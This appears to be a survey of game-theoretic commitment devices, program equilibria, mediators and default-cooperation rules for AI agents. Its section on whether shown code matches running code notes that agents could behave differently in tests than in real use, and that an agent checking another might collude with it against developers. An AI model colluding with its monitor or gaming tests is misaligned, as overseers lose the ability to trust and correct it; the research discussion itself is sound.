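# Commitment devices and default-cooperation rules among AI agents

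## The dilemma, and the ways a rule can change it

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that plans a step, carries it out with tools, and checks the result before going on to the next. Organisations already run such agents, and Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect agents from different organisations to deal with one another increasingly often, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. These agents' interests will often overlap only in part. Web crawlers are an early case. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) describes crawlers competing for training data on small code-hosting sites. Each crawler gained by downloading fast, but their combined traffic took some of the sites down, so they all lost access to the data there.

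A commitment device binds an agent's later action, or changes its payoff, in a way that others can rely on. Under a default-cooperation rule, an agent cooperates unless it opts out or some stated condition holds, such as the other side's defection. Researchers mostly study both remedies in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher usually get credit for discovering the game at the Rand Corporation around 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

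### The standard example

Two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, uses the same numbers. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do, or even know B's payoffs. An action strictly dominates another when it does better against everything the other player might do. Defection strictly dominates cooperation for both agents, so if each reasons correctly about its own payoffs, they end with 1 each when they could have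 had 2.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one agent defects, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too, so that outcome is not an equilibrium either. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, since an agent that switches to cooperation while the other still defects lowers its payoff from 1 to 0.

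Games with several stages need a stricter test. Suppose A can first offer B an agreement that makes a lone defector pay 1.5 to the player it exploited. B accepts or refuses, and then both move. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse this agreement in *Get It in Writing*, using a matrix whose payoffs are all lower by 3. Under the agreement, a lone defector and its partner each end up with 1.5. Cooperating therefore earns more than defecting against both a cooperator (2 rather than 1.5) and a defector (1.5 rather than 1), so cooperation is now the dominant action.

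Suppose B plans to refuse every offer and A plans to make none. Without an agreement, both defect. These plans form a Nash equilibrium because A gains nothing by making an offer that B would refuse, and B's plan doesn't affect its payoff if no offer comes. But if an offer did arrive, B would get 2 by accepting and 1 by refusing, so its plan to refuse is an empty threat. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out empty threats by requiring that no player could gain by deviating at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

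### One meeting or many

The discussion so far concerns a one-shot game, which the agents play once. In a repeated game, the same agents meet again and can respond to each other's earlier moves. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the players did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on a draft, pointed out that this did not show that defecting in a single round is irrational. He also distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games with no fixed end.

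If both agents know which round is the last, defection is dominant in that round. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't secure later cooperation, so the agents defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists therefore usually give the game a continuation probability, the chance that another round follows. If it is high enough compared with the gain from a single defection, cooperation can be an equilibrium, though mutual defection in every round remains one as well.

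### Why independent learners drift to defection

The argument from dominance assumes an agent that reasons about the matrix. Agents that only adjust to their own results tend to arrive at the same place. Let x be the probability that A cooperates and y the probability that B does. In the standard example cooperation costs the cooperator 1 and gives the other agent 2, so A's average payoff is

1 + 2y − x.

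A does better by lowering x, whatever y is. B's payoff is 1 + 2x − y, so B likewise does better by lowering y. If both start out cooperating 90 per cent of the time, each earns 1.9. When both have fallen to 50 per cent, each earns 1.5, and at zero each earns 1. Each time an agent lowers its cooperation rate, the other loses twice what it gains, but its learning signal doesn't include that loss.

Simpler learners can take a long time to reach mutual defection. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and usually picks the action with the higher estimate, but occasionally explores by trying another. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, simulated Q-learners with no memory of past moves and found that they fell into irregular cycles of cooperation and defection when defecting gained little. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless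 Algorithmic Collusion*, proved that such cooperation does not last if the agents keep exploring, however rarely, because only mutual defection is stable in the long run. In their simulations, play eventually reached mutual defection even when a lone defector earned just 7 per cent more than a mutual cooperator, compared with 50 per cent more in the standard example. This can take so long that a short experiment may record cooperation that would eventually disappear.

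Repeating the game does not automatically lead learners to cooperate either. Piche and colleagues trained open language models from several families on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, rewarding each side only for its own payoff. All the models began with rewards above the level of mutual defection, but their rewards fell towards that level during training. Even without such training, the current models that Tewolde and colleagues tested nearly always defect in the one-shot game.

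Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give a condition for when an agent gains by cooperating more. They consider agents whose reciprocity is the probability of cooperating after a partner has cooperated, minus the probability of cooperating after a partner has defected. An agent gains by cooperating more only if its partner's reciprocity exceeds the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit it confers, a ratio of 1/2 in the standard example. In a one-shot game, agents cannot respond to each other's moves, so reciprocity is zero and the incentive is always to cooperate less. In a simulated population of 2,500 repeated-game learners, all agents ended up defecting unconditionally when they learned at the same speed. When learning speeds varied, the population approached generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and forgives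 some defections, because the slow learners kept their reciprocity long enough for cooperation to be beneficial.

### A promise is not a commitment

Suppose A tells B that it will cooperate. If B believes this and cooperates, A gets 3 by breaking its word and 2 by keeping it. If B doesn't believe it and defects, A gets 1 by breaking its word and 0 by keeping it. The message doesn't change the payoffs, so A still does better by defecting whatever B does. Tewolde and colleagues therefore list non-binding talk among the arrangements that cannot resolve the dilemma.

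A commitment is something that other agents have reason to believe will hold when the time comes, but not every commitment helps. If A binds itself to cooperate no matter what, B will defect to get 3. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a stronger kind, in which A binds itself to cooperate if and only if B cooperates. B then chooses between 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, so it prefers to cooperate. A conditional commitment by one side is enough to produce mutual cooperation, provided that B can verify it and that A's move actually depends on B's.

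A device that makes a promise believable can also make a threat believable. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the power to commit could enable extortion and brinkmanship, or leave people without recourse when a commitment turns out badly.

### What a rule changes and what it needs

Rules that might help do one of four things, and they differ in what someone has to see and who has to act.

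| What the rule does | Examples | What must be observable | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes an action | A platform that blocks a forbidden request | The attempted action, before it takes effect | Whoever controls the environment the agents act in |
| Changes payoffs | Fines, contracts with transfers, deposits | Who did what, after the event | Whoever can move the payoffs: a court, a payment system, other agents willing to punish |
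| Makes one agent's move depend on the other's | Conditional commitments, mediators, tit-for-tat | The other's commitment, code, delegation or past moves | The program or mediator that makes the move; in repeated play, the players |
| Changes the outcome when nobody acts | A cooperative option already selected | Whether the agent changed the setting | Whoever designs the interface |

Removing the option to defect works only if the rule removes it for both agents. If only A loses the option, B still earns more by defecting. This kind of enforcement prevents violations rather than punishing them, so the gatekeeper has to recognise defection in advance. That is easy in a game with two labelled buttons but much harder when an agent can defect by doing a job badly.

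A fine leaves the choice open but lowers the payoff from defecting. In the standard example, defecting gains an agent exactly 1 whatever the other does, so a fine above 1 on every defection makes cooperation dominant. If only half of all defections are detected, the fine must exceed 2. The enforcer must also know who defected, so Christoffersen and colleagues rely either on contracts that can refer to every agent's action or on states of the world that reveal who deviated. In their model the transfer is part of the reward, so no agent can break a contract. Outside a simulation, somebody has to hold the money. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists escrow payments, legal contracts and assurance contracts (pledges that bind only if enough others pledge), and suggests that agents could connect to the versions people already use.

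Conditional rules need the most information. An agent that responds to past behaviour must either recognise a partner it has met before or have a trustworthy record of what a new partner did elsewhere, and such a record requires a way to verify identity. A mediator is a third party that publishes a plan and moves for every agent that delegates to it. It needs to see only who has delegated, but the agents must trust it, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites work on auctions in which the auctioneer gains by exploiting what it learns from the bidders.

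Who can enforce a rule depends on how the agents are governed. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. If one organisation governs every agent, it can impose controls on the whole system. If several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, no single organisation can impose such controls. The open internet has no central authority, so a rule has to rely on public infrastructure or on how the agents respond to one another.

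### Two meanings of "default"

A prefilled default is an option already selected for the agent, which stands unless the agent changes it. It doesn't change the available actions or their payoffs, so defection remains dominant in the standard example, and an agent that only maximises its payoff will override a cooperative default whenever doing so takes little effort. The default can affect only agents that fail to act or that respond to how a choice is presented. People often respond to defaults. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) reviews earlier human experiments in which a default initially shifted how much people took from a shared resource, but the effect faded over later rounds once the default was gone.

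In its other sense, a default is a norm of cooperating unless given cause not to. An example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. This default is part of the agent's strategy rather than the screen or prompt in front of it, and it needs a record of what the partner did. Against a constant defector, an agent that keeps accepting a prefilled cooperative option gets 0 every round, while a tit-for-tat player gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every round after that. The tit-for-tat player therefore loses only one point in learning that its partner defects. In a one-shot game, the norm gives no protection because there is no later round in which to use what the agent learned.

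### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show that a rule makes cooperation an equilibrium, and under which assumptions, but it usually cannot show that agents will reach that equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each support cooperation in subgame-perfect equilibrium. They also note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under the same rules.

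Evolutionary simulations, in which successful strategies spread through a population, can show which strategies a population arrives at, but the result depends heavily on how strategies spread. In the imitation studies that Wolfe and Plotkin review, populations usually moved towards unconditional defection, and adding mutation made them cycle indefinitely between cooperation and defection. Wolfe and Plotkin's own gradient learners, using the same set of strategies, could settle near generous tit-for-tat.

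Reinforcement learning experiments show how training pressure affects an actual policy, but they tend to be small and unstable. Piche and colleagues found a training method that produced reciprocal agents in two-player games, yet two of their eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three runs on a different model family broke down into malformed output.

Experiments with language models allow the cleanest comparisons between rules, because the experimenter can hold the game fixed and change only the rule. But the wording of the prompt can also affect the result. Across seven models, Montero-Porras and colleagues found that the same model could follow a prefilled option under one wording and ignore it under a trivial rewording. The prisoner's dilemma is also very likely in the models' training data, so careful experimenters remove its name and relabel the moves, though this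 may not be enough.

Simulated markets and societies let many agents trade, talk and punish over long periods, and can expose failures that a two-player matrix game can't represent. But it is harder to attribute a result to one rule when so much happens at once, and the designer still chooses what counts as harm. Records of agents in real use involve real stakes and real enforcers, but they seldom include a comparison group. When agents behave well under a rule, the cause may therefore be who chose to join, or the ordinary contracts between the firms that own the agents.

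## Theory of conditional commitments and programs that read each other

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a player can gain by giving up some of its freedom of action. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, trace the observation to him and give delegation as an example. A player who sends a representative with an irreversible instruction to play one strategy is committed to it, and the other player has to choose its best reply to that strategy.

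An unconditional commitment by one player helps only if the other player's best reply depends on what the first player does. In the prisoner's dilemma it doesn't, because defection is dominant, so player A has to commit to cooperate if player B cooperates and to defect otherwise. Schelling also considered conditional commitments. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) quotes his remark that a player "must commit himself to a conditional choice".

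In a one-sided commitment of this kind, A publishes a rule and B reads it before acting. If both bind themselves to rules at the same time, the rules may not determine what happens. Kalai and colleagues point out that when both players commit to match each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their commitments. When one commits to match and the other to do the opposite, no pair of actions fits. Similarly, no pair of prices fits if two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50. Much of the later theory is about how to write "I cooperate if you are committed to do the same" so that it always has a definite meaning.

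### Rules about rules

Nigel Howard's answer in 1971 was to arrange the rules in levels, creating what he called metagames. At the bottom level, a player picks an action. At each higher level, the player picks a rule for responding to the other player's choice one level down. In the standard example, B has four rules for responding to A's action: always cooperate, always defect, match A, or do the opposite of A. If A picks an action while B picks one of these rules, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome, because if B matches and A cooperates, B gains by switching to "always defect".

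Cooperation becomes possible one level further up. Suppose A's rule is to cooperate if B has chosen to match, and to defect otherwise. If B matches, both get 2. If B switches to "always defect", it gets 1, and under either of its other two rules it cooperates while A defects and gets 0. A can't gain by deviating either, because against a matching opponent it gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

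The number of rules grows fast. A has 16 to choose from at this level, and the next level has 65,536. Kalai and colleagues suspect that this complexity is why Howard's model found few applications. Bastianello and Ismail more simply let players condition directly on each other's actions, and they specify what happens when the rules don't settle on an outcome. If several outcomes fit the rules and one is best for everyone, that one stands, so two agents that each match the other's action cooperate. If the rules yield no such outcome, all players get the worst payoff in the game. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is then an equilibrium, but this depends heavily on the penalty. With four or more players, the penalty can support any outcome, because the players can choose rules under which any lone deviation triggers it. Someone outside the game would also have to impose it.

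### A program that recognises its own text

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player gives a program to a computer, which runs them all. Programs can read each other, so players can condition on the text of each other's programs instead of on each other's actions. This works because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read, a double role that John von Neumann described in the 1940s. For example, a program can cooperate if the other player's program is identical to itself and defect otherwise.

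Comparing two files always finishes, so the circularity disappears. If both players submit this program, the texts match and each gets 2. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither player gains by replacing its program, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and they cooperate even though they play only once.

The same method works well beyond the prisoner's dilemma. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to, which is 1 in the standard example. Tennenholtz proves that players can sustain any set of strategies, including independently randomised ones, that gives each of them at least its threat point. Each program contains the agreed plan and a punishment for every player, and it punishes whichever player submitted a different text. Economists call such a result a folk theorem, after a similar one for repeated games. In repeated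 games, players punish a deviation in later rounds, whereas these programs punish it in the same round.

Kalai and colleagues replace programs with commitment devices of any kind. In their model, a device may respond to the other player's device, but never to the action it produces. In their example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who always defects, or a flexible one, who cooperates only when facing another flexible lawyer. Either spouse can also cooperate or defect without a lawyer. With the standard payoffs, the spouse choosing the row gets the following:

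| | Other hires flexible | Other hires tough | Other has no lawyer, cooperates | Other has no lawyer, defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires flexible | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Hires tough | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| No lawyer, cooperates | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| No lawyer, defects | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives and is better when the other spouse also hires one. The two rows without a lawyer make the arrangement voluntary, because a spouse can play the original game and no device on the other side can detect in advance which action that spouse will take.

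The commitment devices in the folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues can also produce outcomes that independent randomising can't. Suppose two agents can each fight or give way. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both give way, and if only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If each independently fights with probability p, each can expect 10p − 8p², which is at most 3.125. If a fair coin picks which one fights, each can expect 5. To replace the coin, each device includes a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of their sum decides who fights. That fractional part is random as long as either number is, so neither agent can bias the result. If an agent submits a different plan, the other uses its harshest strategy against it. Kalai and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, some set of devices supports every payoff pair that a joint lottery can produce,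 provided each player gets at least its threat point.

These results assume that the agents know each other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to agents with private information, who can commit to disclosing it only if certain conditions are met. In some of its examples, conditional disclosure allows an efficient outcome that unconditional disclosure doesn't.

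### Cooperation by proof

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are hard to use when different firms write the agents. An extra space or comment is enough to make two such programs defect against each other, even though they would behave identically. A more robust program would respond to its opponent's behavior and ignore the wording of the code.

One way is to have the program try to prove how its opponent will act. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe the standard example, FairBot, which Bárász and colleagues proposed in 2014. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch later worked out the logic for programs that must eventually stop searching for a proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*,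 call the bounded program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a fixed length, cooperates if one shows that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other, provided that the length limit is large enough. This is hard to guess, because each program cooperates only if it first proves that the other will, which depends on what the other proves about it, and so on. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95 per cent expected the search to run out and both programs to defect.

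The programs cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Under this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P. Here P is "both programs cooperate". Each program's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof of P, so a proof short enough for both to find would make P true. The system can prove this from the code, and therefore it can prove P. Critch's bounded version of the theorem adds that the proof is short enough for the programs to find. The proof avoids an infinite regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "if the agents verify this sentence, they will cooperate".

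A sound system proves only true statements, so DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects. An owner that replaces DUPOC with a defecting program therefore gets a payoff of 1, and the cooperative pair is an equilibrium. DUPOC also cooperates with many programs that share none of its text, as long as it can verify that they will cooperate.

CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is the default-cooperation counterpart of DUPOC. With a proof limit of 10 characters, it can't prove that even a constant defector defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds that proof and defects. But Löb's theorem applies to CUPOD too, with "both programs defect" in place of P, so two copies of CUPOD with a large enough limit defect against each other. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to open up their inner workings should first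 move from CUPOD-like policies towards DUPOC-like ones.

Earlier work left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. In November 2026, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled this for a specific proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC turns it into CUPOD, and the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of equal length. The two programs' proof searches therefore succeed or fail together, so one program cooperates and the other defects. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. In the standard example, DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines.

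Cooperating by default thus works badly between programs that can read each other, at least when a program drops the default only on proof that the other will defect. Such a program loses to the cautious program and, if the programs examine each other closely enough, also fails against a copy of itself.

The main practical difficulty is that searching for a proof by going through every possible text in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues reply that the programs could try the known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second, though they concede a trade-off between speed and how much the two programs may differ. Lin and colleagues add that no general procedure can verify the behaviour of arbitrary programs, and that another agent cannot make sense of a neural network's weights by reading them.

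### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also find out what its opponent does by simulating it. If two programs always simulate each other, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. Oesterheld compares it to tit-for-tat, with the simulation standing in for the previous round.

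When the program meets a copy of itself, each run starts another with probability 1 − ε. The chain eventually ends, after 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The last run cooperates without starting another, and each earlier run copies the move of the run it started, so both agents always cooperate.

To see when defecting against this program pays, suppose that A runs it and that B's program cooperates with probability q. A then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. In the standard example B's payoff is 1, plus twice A's probability of cooperating, minus B's own:

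1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is above 0 but below 1/2, B's expected payoff rises with q, so B does best by always cooperating, which gets it 2. A constant defector gets 1 + 2ε, which is 1.1 when ε is 0.05. At 1/2, B gets 2 whatever it does, and above 1/2 it gains by defecting. A smaller ε lowers a defector's payoff but requires more computation.

Two firms' agents don't need the same program text, or even the same method, to cooperate. Oesterheld (2022) discusses this in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Suppose A runs the simulating program and B runs DUPOC. If B finds a proof that A cooperates, B cooperates, so A's simulation of B returns cooperation and A cooperates too. A proof that A cooperates would therefore make A cooperate, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

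*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers simulation more practical than proof, but notes that Oesterheld's program doesn't generally work with three or more players. With three players, each run may have to simulate two others, so if ε is below 1/2, each run starts more than one new run on average and the process may never end. If all the programs read from one shared sequence of random numbers, every branch at a given depth can stop together. Cooper and colleagues show that without this shared randomness, simulating programs can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

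### When selfish learning turns to cooperation

These programs are fixed code, whereas most current AI agents get their behaviour from training. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies learners whose behaviour depends partly on each other's internal settings. Agents A and B each have one adjustable number, a and b respectively. A's probability of cooperating is a smooth increasing function of a + γb, and B's is the same function of b + γa. The coupling γ measures how strongly each agent responds to the other's number. Each agent adjusts its own number by gradient ascent, taking small steps in whichever direction raises its own payoff.

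Suppose both numbers start at zero, so that each agent cooperates half the time. If A raises a slightly, its own probability of cooperating goes up by some small amount d, and B's goes up by γd. In the standard example A loses d and gains 2γd, so it gains overall if γ is above 1/2. Todorov and colleagues derive the threshold for any symmetric two-action game:

γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S).

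R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection, T the payoff to a lone defector and S the payoff to the player it exploits. The standard payoffs give 1/2. In simulations of four games, with 20 random starts at each level of coupling, average cooperation crossed 50% close to the predicted level of coupling.

The same limit of 1/2 applies to Oesterheld's program and to reciprocity in Wolfe and Plotkin's repeated games. In all three settings, A gains from cooperating more only if B responds by raising its own cooperation by more than half of A's increase.

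But a cooperative point that attracts learners need not be an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, T = 5, S = 0 and P = 1, the threshold is 3/7. At a coupling of 0.7, well above the threshold, an agent at the fully cooperative corner could still gain about 1 point by making a large change to its number. Gradient ascent takes small steps and can miss such a change, but an owner looking for an advantage might find it. At a coupling of 1.5, the corner was an equilibrium.

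Todorov and colleagues also let small neural networks learn the coupling along with everything else. Networks that started with a coupling of 1.5 reached high joint payoffs, but those that started at zero did not reliably do so. Selfish learning can make use of transparency that agents already respond to, but it doesn't reliably teach them to respond to it.

### Too many equilibria

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under these devices. For example, it is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire tough lawyers, although either spouse would lose nothing by switching to a flexible one. Adding more devices creates many more equilibria. Kalai and colleagues admit that their result requires a high degree of coordination, because the agents have to pick matching devices from a very large set.

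They reply that agents can talk first. A buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office are unlikely to pick the same contract by chance, but they usually do after some non-binding discussion. So although talk alone can't resolve the prisoner's dilemma, it can help agents choose among binding arrangements. *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018), a preliminary draft, instead has a designer choose the commitment protocol. It proves that some protocol always achieves Pareto efficiency, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse, though an efficient outcome may still split the gains unevenly.

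Evolution might also favour cooperative programs. Duclaux and colleagues put eight programs into a simulated population in which the more successful ones spread. The equilibria included mutual defection and a mixture in which both players cooperated 11 times in 18. Yet every population they sampled ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5 per cent of those with a library of ten programs. DUPOC often survived alongside programs that always cooperate, which a later defector could easily exploit. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers chose the programs and the population couldn't invent new ones, such as a defector designed to get round the rules.

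### Is the code on show the code that runs?

In Tennenholtz's model, one computer reads the programs and runs them, so the program each player shows is the one that runs. Two firms that host their own agents have no such guarantee, because either firm could show a program that cooperates and run one that defects.

Duclaux and colleagues consider a setting where each agent can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other side but plays whatever action its owner wants. They prove that if each owner settles on a single program, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Older work on delegation is less clear-cut. Kalai and colleagues cite one argument that representatives whose instructions nobody can see don't really change a game's equilibria, and another that they can if the equilibrium has to rule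 out empty threats.

Simulation has the same problem. Oesterheld's program relies on B's program behaving the same way in a simulation as in the actual game, but a program that can tell the two apart can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game. Duclaux and colleagues similarly argue that tests deter bad behaviour in AI systems only if the systems can't distinguish tests from real use.

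One option is a host that both sides trust to run their programs and carry out the moves, which is similar to a mediator. Another is for agents to rely on partial information about each other's programs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that agents can sustain cooperation when each sees only a score for how different their programs are. If an agent becomes more inclined to defect, it also becomes less similar to its partner, and the partner then defects more. The score still has to reflect the programs that actually run.

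In their simulations, Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency, or how much each program could learn about the other, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (its exact identity). Programs that cooperated only when at least 80 per cent sure of a suitable opponent all defected at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every population reached it. Programs that needed to be only 50 per cent sure cooperated from 0.14 upwards, and those that demanded certainty needed full transparency. These results used signals about how the programs behave, and signals based on code similarity lowered the threshold for the 50 per cent programs to 0.07.

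Duclaux and colleagues see this as a danger as much as an opportunity. Developers sometimes rely on one AI agent to check another, and if the two cooperate, they are colluding against the developers. In that setting, a designer may want to keep transparency below the threshold.

### Threats and races to commit first

The devices that enforce an even split can also enforce an uneven one. Suppose A publishes its program first, and the program cooperates 60 per cent of the time if B's program always cooperates, but otherwise always defects. If B's program always cooperates, A averages 2.4 and B averages 1.2. If B refuses, it gets at most 1. B will therefore accept if it cares only about its own payoff, and the result is still Pareto efficient. Neither agent has broken a rule, but this is the sort of extortion that Hammond and colleagues warn about.

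B would have gained just as much by publishing such a program first, so each agent has a reason to commit early, even before it knows much about the other. If both commit to such demands, neither finds an opponent that always cooperates, so both defect and get 1, which is the outcome that commitments are supposed to prevent.

In Tennenholtz's model, the players submit their programs simultaneously, so neither has a head start within the game. They can still submit incompatible demands, and an owner can still announce its program in advance. The target of a demand can also refuse to bargain. If B runs DUPOC, it finds no proof that A will certainly cooperate, so it defects and limits A's payoff to 1. If A knows this in advance, its best choice is a program that cooperates fully. But if A has already fixed its demand, B loses 0.2 by refusing. The protection therefore works best when A knows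 B's policy before fixing its demand, which again gives B a reason to commit early.

A more modest approach is to make clashes less harmful. Theorists call a change in the agents' instructions a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every owner at least as well off, however the agents would have played. The owners of A and B could let their agents make demands as before, but agree that whenever both would have defected, each will cooperate half the time. Each owner then gets an average of 1.5 from a clash instead of 1. The owners don't have to agree on a fair division or predict how the bargaining will go.

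The guarantee holds only if the agents keep bargaining as though a clash still yielded 1. If B took the softer fallback into account, it would reject A's offer of 1.2 and wait for 1.5. A would then get 1.5 instead of the 2.4 it would have got under the old instructions, so its owner would be worse off for having agreed. Each owner therefore has to check both how the other's agent will bargain and what it will do after a clash, which requires at least as much transparency as the original commitments did.

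## Theory of mediators and binding contracts

Two firms that can't check which program the other is running could instead delegate their moves to a mediator they both trust. In *Mediators in position auctions*, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) stress that a mediator can't enforce behaviour, because any agent may still play the game directly. The mediator therefore has an effect only if agents choose to use it. In *Strong mediated equilibrium*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) developed the theory for games in which all players know each other's payoffs.

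### Delegating in the standard example

Suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B plays for itself, the mediator defects for A, so A gets the same payoff as it would by defecting. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and it is better than cooperating whatever the other agent does. When both agents delegate, each gets 2 and neither gains by withdrawing.

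The flexible lawyer in the divorce example of Kalai and colleagues leads to the same payoffs. But that lawyer has to recognise what kind of lawyer the other side has, while a mediator only has to know who its clients are.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent facing a defector gets 1 whether it defects or delegates. The equilibrium is fragile, because an agent loses nothing by switching to delegation and gains 1 if the other agent also delegates. A fee for delegating makes it more stable. If the fee is 0.1 and B will either delegate or defect, A should delegate only if it thinks B is more than 10 per cent likely to delegate.

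Owners could also delegate more than a single move to a mediator. The position paper *AI Mediators (2025)* argues for mediating the design of agents, because owners choose prompts, tools and models strategically and the best choice depends on what competitors have built.

### Punishing a holdout

In the prisoner's dilemma, carrying out the mediator's threat to defect doesn't hurt its client, because defection is the client's best reply anyway. In larger groups, it can. Suppose three agents each have 1 point and can contribute it to a pool, which is doubled and split equally among all three. If all contribute, each ends with 2. If one keeps its point while the other two contribute, the holdout ends with 2.33 and the contributors with 1.33 each.

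A mediator acting only for its two remaining clients would keep contributing, since each would get 1.33 instead of the 1 they would get by keeping their points. But then every agent would rather be the holdout. To attract all three, the mediator has to commit to contributing nothing if any agent stays out, so one mistaken refusal can end cooperation for the whole group and leave everyone with 1.

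*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator (2021)* proposes a mediator to which each agent submits a move and states whether the mediator may replace it. The mediator then picks the moves that maximise its clients' total payoff without leaving any client worse off than under the submitted moves. In the standard example, two agents that submit "defect" and delegate each get 2 instead of 1. Delegating is less risky under this design, but the mediator doesn't use its clients to punish agents that stay out, so nothing deters holdouts. In the three-agent pool, it would keep contributing for two clients after the third agent had stayed out.

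### Outcomes a mediator can't reach

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) summarises two general results proved by Monderer and Tennenholtz. First, a mediator needs no message from an agent beyond the decision to delegate, because more elaborate messages don't enlarge the set of equilibrium outcomes. Second, for every symmetric game, where the players' positions are interchangeable, there is a mediator that makes the highest possible total payoff achievable in equilibrium.

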